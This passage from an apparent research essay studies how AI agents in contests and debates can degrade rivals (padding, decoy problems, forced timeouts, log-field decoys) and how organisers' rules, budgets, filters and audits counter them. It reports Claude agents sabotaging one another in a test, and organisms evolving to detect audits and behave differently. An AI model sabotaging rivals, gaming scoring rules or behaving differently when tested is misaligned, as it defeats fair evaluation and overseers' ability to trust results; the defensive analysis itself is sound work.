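Making the loser pay is riskier when the judge can be wrong. The referee on Ethereum checks the final step correctly, so an honest party that can stay in the dispute gets its deposit back. An AI judge that is right three times out of four would take the honest debater's deposit in a quarter of disputes. Large deposits could then discourage honest debaters, especially those with small budgets.

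Tournaments carry over to debate only when the claims are rival answers to the same question. Two false results for the same computation can eliminate each other, but ten false statements in a speech may be consistent with one another, so the honest debater would have to refute each one.

A computation has an agreed starting point and an exact rule for every step, so if two parties get different results, there must be a first step where they disagree, which the referee can check. Some AI work, such as model training, has this structure. *Verde* (2025) settles disputes about how someone trained a model by finding the first training step where the parties differ, then the first mathematical operation in that step where they differ. Checking that one operation instead of the whole training step cuts the referee's work by a factor of about 100.

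The referee may not be able to check the disputed step exactly. *TAO* (2025) covers neural networks run on graphics processors, where two honest parties can get slightly different numbers and disagree about which part of the computation is wrong. It compares the differences with limits measured in advance for each operation, so the referee has to accept some error.

An argument in ordinary language may have no single step that shows who lied, because its premises can be vague and two honest people can disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the referee needs to ask a trusted source only one question, at the first disagreement, and can then ignore the party that lied. But if the source is a person's judgement, one disagreement doesn't prove that anybody lied.

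*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI advisers settle what they can and narrow their remaining disagreement to one precise point for a weak judge to verify. If they could find such a point, this would reproduce the last step of the blockchain game. But an adviser that benefits from a confused judge has little reason to help find it. Even a willing adviser might fail if the argument is obfuscated, because it can't rerun the argument to find where it first went wrong.

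## Budgets, clocks and scoring rules that remove the gain

The blockchain referee in the previous section can settle a dispute by checking a single step. Most contests between AI systems can't be settled that way, so their organisers rely on simpler rules that separate the players' machines, restrict what players can send, set budgets and determine how failures are scored. Each rule stops some degradation strategies but can increase the gain from others.

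### Separate machines

A player can't take processor time or memory from a rival on another machine. The main AI competitions for the strategy game StarCraft run opposing programs on separate machines, as Čertický, Churchill and colleagues explain in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*. When a game ends, the tournament software shuts down every process that wasn't running when the game began. Otherwise a crashed program could leave threads behind and slow down the next program to use that machine.

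The 2025 AI competition for microRTS, a small strategy game built for research, runs both players on one computer, which avoids the unfairness of separate machines that differ in speed. Under the competition's *General Rules*, each player has 100 milliseconds per game cycle and must then stop all its threads so that the other can use the whole processor. The organisers disqualify players that keep computing in the background, which rules out the pondering described earlier. They also run Java's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, just before each player's turn. Otherwise, memory left behind by one player could cause a pause during the other's turn.

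The microRTS rule works only if the organisers notice a violation, whereas separate machines make this kind of interference impossible. An organiser with unequal machines could play each pairing twice, swapping the machines between games. Neither approach protects a workspace that both players can change. In Anthropic's test, Claude agents sabotaged one another even though each had its own machine.

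### Limits on what a player may send

The distant stone of 1997 worked because the board had no edges, so one move could force a rival to store an enormous board. Battlecode, an annual programming contest at MIT, prevents this by using maps between 30 and 60 squares on a side. In the 2026 edition, teams of robot rats compete for cheese. A rat can send its teammates one number per turn, and teams can't send each other text.

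A team can still force its rival to do more computation by filling the rival's view with rats. Suppose a "rat king", which can execute 20,000 instructions per turn, uses 500 on each enemy it sees. Forty enemies would use up all its instructions for the turn. But the price of new rats rises as a team's numbers grow, and the first 40 would cost 2,200 of the 2,500 units of cheese the team starts with. The rising price is probably there to balance the game, but it also makes this kind of overload expensive.

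Limits work less well for language models because a short message can make its recipient do a lot of computation. A cap on message length restricts padding, but a 330-token decoy or a 50-token false claim would fit under most caps. The cap should also cover the whole match, because a player limited to 500 tokens per message can still send 50,000 tokens in a hundred messages. Restricting players to a fixed set of moves stops almost all of these attacks, but players in a debate need to explain themselves.

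### Clocks that count against the slower player

A StarCraft program that computes for too long can hold up the game for both sides, so organisers count slow frames against the program that caused them. The AIIDE competition, the oldest of the three main annual events, has used three thresholds. A program loses if it takes more than 55 milliseconds on over 320 frames, more than a second on over 10 frames, or more than 10 seconds on any one frame.

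This limit discourages deliberate stalling, but an opponent can try to push a program past it. At the game's fastest normal speed, 320 frames last about 13 seconds. A program whose calculations slow down whenever it sees a large army could lose on time while winning the battle. The frame count shows which program was computing during the delay, but not what caused it.

The 2017 AIIDE competition gives an idea of how many timeouts an attacker would need to force to close a gap in wins. The top two programs played almost 3,000 games each and finished 25 wins apart. The runner-up won about 82% of its games, so most forced timeouts would have fallen in games it won anyway. If the timeouts came at random, the runner-up would have needed about 140 of them, or one in every 21 games, to gain 25 wins. A program that won half its games would need only 50 for the same gain.

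The penalty for slowness can be more severe in microRTS, where a program that repeatedly exceeds its 100-millisecond limit is disqualified. An opponent that could provoke those overruns might remove a rival from the entire tournament. The organisers decide how many overruns are too many, so they can consider the cause.

### Charging the sender

A clock could instead charge the sender for some of the work its message causes. Let s be the sender's share of that cost, and let the recipient pay the rest. With an amplification factor of A, the recipient loses

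A × (1 − s) / (1 + A × s)

for every unit the sender loses. However large A is, this can't exceed (1 − s) / s. But the recipient can now waste effort on purpose to run up the sender's bill. Each unit that the recipient pays for costs the sender s / (1 − s).

The table uses an amplification factor of 22, about what the OverThink decoys achieved against o1.

| Sender's share of the cost | Recipient's loss per unit the sender loses | Sender's loss per unit a wasteful recipient pays |
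|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 4 |

With an even split, neither side can make the other lose more compute than it loses itself. But an honest debater who raises a difficult and valid objection would then have half of its opponent's thinking deducted from its own budget. Deducting a smaller share would still block the most lopsided attacks.

Deducting only the tokens used for reading from the sender's budget is safer, because a recipient can't inflate the length of a message. A 1,000-token message sent in the first of twenty rounds would take 20,000 tokens from its sender's budget, because the recipient reads it again each round. This would deter padding but not decoys, which cause most of their work after the recipient has read them. An organiser could estimate that later work by giving each message to a neutral model and deducting the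 tokens it uses from the sender's budget. A sender could then look for messages that slow its rival but not the neutral model.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

A compute meter counts the work a program does and stops or penalizes the program when it reaches a limit. Battlecode's meter counts bytecodes, the basic instructions that a Java program compiles into. An ordinary rat can use 17,500 bytecodes per turn. A program given the same input uses the same number of bytecodes on any computer, so a slow machine can't cause an overrun, and anyone can rerun a match and get the same result.

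When a robot reaches its limit, the engine pauses it and resumes it at the same point on the next turn. An overloaded robot may act on old information, for example by trying to enter a square that another robot has since occupied. But its team doesn't forfeit, so overloading a single robot gains an attacker much less than crashing a program did in 1997.

An instruction count is only a rough measure of work. *Java bytecode hacking for fun and profit*, a guide from a former winner, explains that most instructions count the same toward the limit however much they do, so players benefit from using complex ones. In one example, rewriting a loop cuts each pass from 10 instructions to 7. This leaves the player more of its allowance even if the computer does just as much work.

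To prevent larger abuses, Battlecode adds to a player's instruction count for each new array, or block of memory, according to its length. An integer overflow could defeat a meter like this if its designers didn't guard against it. A standard 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding more makes it wrap round to a negative number. If the amount added for an array is negative, the player gains instructions instead of using them. This can happen even when there is too little memory to create the array, if the meter updates the count first.

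Training can produce solutions that exploit an overflow even if nobody is looking for one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions applied so much force that the simulator's number overflowed and the force was recorded as zero, so they received perfect scores for a gentle landing.

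A limit on elapsed time would have stopped the evolved programs that slept forever to stay under a limit on processor time. Battlecode limits both instructions and time. A team that exceeds its total execution time loses the whole set of games, even if every robot stayed within its instruction allowance. The time limit catches programs that run slowly without using many counted instructions, but it brings back the problems of a real clock, including a severe penalty for slowness that an opponent might have caused.

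Refunding unused compute gives opponents another reason to waste it. In 2012, Battlecode let robots convert unused instructions into energy. The guide's author and teammates wrote a "hibernation" routine that used 69 instructions per turn, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for a typical robot, and could sustain about twice the usual number of robots. Under such a rule, an opponent that makes a robot use more instructions reduces its energy immediately, even if the robot stays within its allowance. With a fixed allowance and no refund, the extra work does no harm until the robot runs short of instructions.

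### Who gets the points after a failure

If the rules count a timeout as a loss, a player has a reason to make its rival time out, but if they excuse timeouts, a losing player has a reason to fake one.

Two equally good players play a series of games. Halfway through each game, one of them is ahead and has an 80% chance of winning. Each player is ahead in half of the games, so a player that always plays on scores 0.50 on average. The table shows the average score of a player that instead interferes in every game where it is behind at the halfway point, either by faking its own failure or by making its rival fail. The scores assume that the interference always works and that nobody interferes in a replay.

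| Rule for an unfinished game | Player fakes a failure when behind | Player makes its rival fail when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit by the player that failed | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One replay from the start | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Void, with the game left out of the average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each player gets its chance of winning at that point | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The failed player gets 0 and its rival gets its chance of winning | 0.40 | 0.50 |

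Forfeits discourage a player from faking its own failure, but of the three rules they most reward sabotaging the opponent. Replays and voids treat faking and sabotage the same, because the result doesn't depend on who failed. Voiding games seemed harmless in the earlier calculation only because the failures there were unrelated to the score. A player that chooses which games to spoil can void only those it is likely to lose.

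Scoring the position removes both incentives, but it needs a reliable estimate of who was winning. If the estimate gives a losing player a 30% chance when the true figure is 20%, that player gains by stopping the game. A chess engine can often make a good estimate, but an AI judge that has read only half a debate may not be able to.

The last rule gives no credit for a rival's failure, but sabotage would still lower the rival's average, here from 0.50 to 0.10. The payoffs in the 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament had the same weakness.

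An organiser can use different rules for different failures. The StarCraft software replays games that were in progress when its server shut down, which is safe as long as players can't affect the server. A program that crashes because of its own code could still forfeit, provided its opponent had no way to trigger the crash. The difficult cases are failures that depended on something the opponent sent.

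### Practice in language-model leagues

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) sets eight language models against one another in six games. In each of 15 rounds, the models edit programs that then play for them, usually in 1,000 simulated games. If one player's program is invalid, the other player wins the round, and if both are invalid, the round is a tie.

This resembles the 1997 forfeit rule but is much less open to abuse. The software checks each program before the games start, and each model edits its program in a separate container (an isolated software environment), so a rival can't easily make the program fail the check. The danger increases once play begins, because the programs then share one container. A program that started extra threads there might slow its rival unless the individual game prevented it.

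CodeClash limits editing to 30 turns per round instead of a fixed time, so a slow connection doesn't put a model at a disadvantage, even though waiting for the models takes up most of the running time. A model can still run out of turns, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically used 23 of its 30, so a distraction that wasted eight could leave it with unfinished code.

The game logs could carry such a distraction. After each round, the organisers copy them into both players' folders, where the models can read them before editing. In Battlesnake, one of the six games, the log includes a "shout" field that can hold a short message from each snake's program. A program could use this field to plant a decoy for the model that edits the rival program. Yang and colleagues did not test this. Most models made little use of the logs, often stopping after the first few lines or a simple count of wins, which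 would limit their exposure to a decoy.

In another test, each player could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5 did so in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. These results suggest that a player could ignore its rival's code, and so avoid any traps in it, without losing much. They don't show that reading the code was harmful, since nobody had planted traps in it.

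In Core War, also in CodeClash, programs take turns executing instructions in a shared memory, and each is written to disable the other. Human players have long used attacks that overwrite a rival's code with instructions that keep creating useless processes. The rival still gets its full share of turns but wastes most of them. This attack is part of the game in Core War, but an equal compute budget would not prevent a similar attack in other contests.

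Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, use a single budget for everything an agent does in a programming contest called USACOArena. The agent can continue only while

action cost + α × elapsed time ≤ budget

where the action cost covers tokens, hints and tests, and α sets the price of time. Agents rank first by the difficulty-weighted number of problems they solve, and then by how little credit they use. Wrong submissions add to the credit used in a tie-break but don't bring an agent closer to its limit.

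A single budget covering both tokens and time stops an agent from escaping a token limit by taking longer, but it also means that every delay uses up some of the budget. When the researchers compared commercial models, they set α to zero so that time didn't count, because counting network delays would have been unfair. This removed any advantage from slowing a rival's connection, along with the reward for working quickly. Measuring time on the provider's server would exclude network delays, but not delays caused by other customers or by a rival flooding the service.

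### Budgets that survive a restart

An agent that gets a new budget each time it restarts has no real limit. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a budget for each part of a task and doesn't renew it if the agent retries or changes its plan. A trusted program sets these budgets from the agent's normal use. Before every call to the model, the program reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest permitted answer, then returns what the model didn't use. If the remaining budget can't cover the reservation, the call doesn't go ahead. Total use stays below the cap as long as the trusted program and its token counts are sound.

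A separate recovery pool, which cannot be refilled, lets the agent resume interrupted work a limited number of times. The table shows results with a Qwen model on customer-service and similar tasks, with each attack at the highest intensity tested. The comparison agent had the same task plan but no such budgets.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Effect of the budgets on success |
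|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None, 76% either way |
| Four 128-kilobyte additions that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| One 512-kilobyte tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Fell by 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The budgets work best against a single huge result, cutting token use by 77% with little effect on success. Against padding that stays in the context, they save 23% of the tokens but lower the success rate by 14 points. A company might accept the lower success rate to control its bill, but a player in a match would probably prefer to use more tokens and finish.

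Averaged over all intensities, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks under the three attacks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it. A hard limit with no recovery pool would therefore make a player much easier to disable. Even with the pool, the agent's success rate stayed well below the 76% it achieved when it was not attacked.

The method also needs tasks where the trusted program can verify progress, for example by checking whether an order now appears in a database. A debate has no equivalent record, so the program couldn't easily distinguish useful thinking from thinking that makes no progress.

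Another approach is to screen out messages that would use a lot of compute before the main model reads them. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares each message with known attacks, searches it for known attack text, and then has a language model assess whatever remains. On four types of attack against Llama 2, it scored between 95 and 100 on F1, which combines catching attacks with avoiding false alarms. A simple filter for unnatural text scored only 37 on attacks written in ordinary language, but did slightly better than SHIELD on one of the other types.

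SHIELD can reject a recognised attack within about 0.16 seconds, but a harmless message has to pass all three stages, which takes about 1.76 seconds. In a fast game, the filter itself could cause the delay that an attacker wants. SHIELD learns about a new attack only after one has got through, and that one success might decide the match.

Attackers can also target the screening model. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest tightly limiting the tokens it can use and treating any message that makes it reach the limit as suspicious. This protects the screening model but may also flag an honest argument that is hard to assess, and discarding that argument under the rules penalizes its sender for its difficulty.

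### Making small delays matter less

Financial markets have tried to reduce the value of being slightly faster. The US stock exchange IEX uses a "speed bump", which delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through a long coil of fibre. IEX updates the prices of certain orders without this delay, so a fast trader can't exploit an outdated price before the exchange corrects it. The exemption matters because if everything were delayed equally, the order of arrival wouldn't change.

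A speed bump wouldn't help the slower seller in the simulated market described earlier. If one seller answers in 2.0 seconds and another in 2.3, adding one second to both times still leaves the first seller ahead.

A batch auction does remove that lead. The exchange collects orders for a short period and treats all those in the same batch as having arrived together. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions of this kind, held perhaps every tenth of a second. If news arrives at a random moment and one trader is δ seconds slower than another, the delay puts them in different batches with a probability of about

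δ / length of the batch

provided the delay is shorter than the batch. A trader that slows a rival by a thousandth of a second would therefore gain an advantage only about 1% of the time with batches of a tenth of a second. In continuous trading, the same delay could decide every race.

An AI buyer could use the same principle by waiting ten seconds and then comparing all the offers in random order, since a model may still prefer whichever offer it reads first. A seller could no longer win by delaying a rival by 0.4 seconds, unless the rival was already close to the deadline. But a burst of messages just before the deadline could still keep others from submitting or updating their offers. Longer batches also make everyone wait, so this method suits purchases and debates better than fighting games.

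### Testing whether a win came from degradation

Organisers can start by recording how each game ended and how many tokens each side read, wrote and used for reasoning. A player deserves a closer look if opponents time out far more often against it than against others, or if its short messages are repeatedly followed by very long reasoning from the other side. StarCraft's tournament software already monitors timeouts and crashes during every game. For language models, organisers also need the provider's records of reasoning tokens.

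Sabotage and good play can look the same in these records, because a strong move can also make an opponent think for a long time. A more direct test is to rerun the game with a larger budget for the victim. If the victim then wins, its limited budget was part of the reason it lost.

Extra budget may help a player even without an attack, so the organiser needs to measure that effect for comparison. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models improve game programs against archived human entries, with a fixed number of practice matches and evaluations. The benefit of a larger budget varied by game. Tripling both allowances for GLM-5.3 left its best result unchanged in two games and moved it from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in two others. These budgets covered practice between matches, not thinking during them, but extra thinking budget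 needs the same comparison.

Suppose a victim's average score against a suspected player rises from 0.30 to 0.48 when its budget triples, but only from 0.50 to 0.52 against other opponents of similar strength. The gain is 0.16 larger against the suspect. With 100 games in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.19, so the result could be chance. With 400 games in each, the margin would be just under 0.10. Playing those 1,600 games is easy for small programs but expensive for language models.

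The organiser can also shorten or paraphrase the suspected player's messages and run the match again. This should remove the effect of padding but leave a sound argument with most of its force. Rewriting can also remove useful details, as it did in the OverThink tests, so the organiser should rewrite the other players' messages in the same way and compare how much each player's results worsen.

The table shows what each test would probably find.

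| Source of the win | Larger budget for the victim | Shortened or paraphrased messages |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that exhausts the victim | Advantage shrinks | Advantage shrinks |
| Padding that makes the victim reason worse | Little change | Advantage shrinks |
| Decoy problem | Advantage shrinks if the victim ran short | Advantage shrinks if the rewrite removes the decoy |
| Obfuscated argument | Little change unless the increase is enormous | Little change |
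| Better play or argument | May shrink a little | Little change |

Neither test separates an obfuscated argument from a good one. To tell them apart, an organiser would need an independent answer to the question, or a protocol that limits obfuscated arguments from the start.

A player may also behave differently if it can recognise an audit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to remove digital organisms that had evolved to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop reproducing there. When he made the inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms began to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed. He succeeded by tracking reproduction rates across generations in the main environment. Contest organisers could similarly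 select ordinary matches at random, change only the victim's budget or the wording of the messages, and keep comparing results over many matches.
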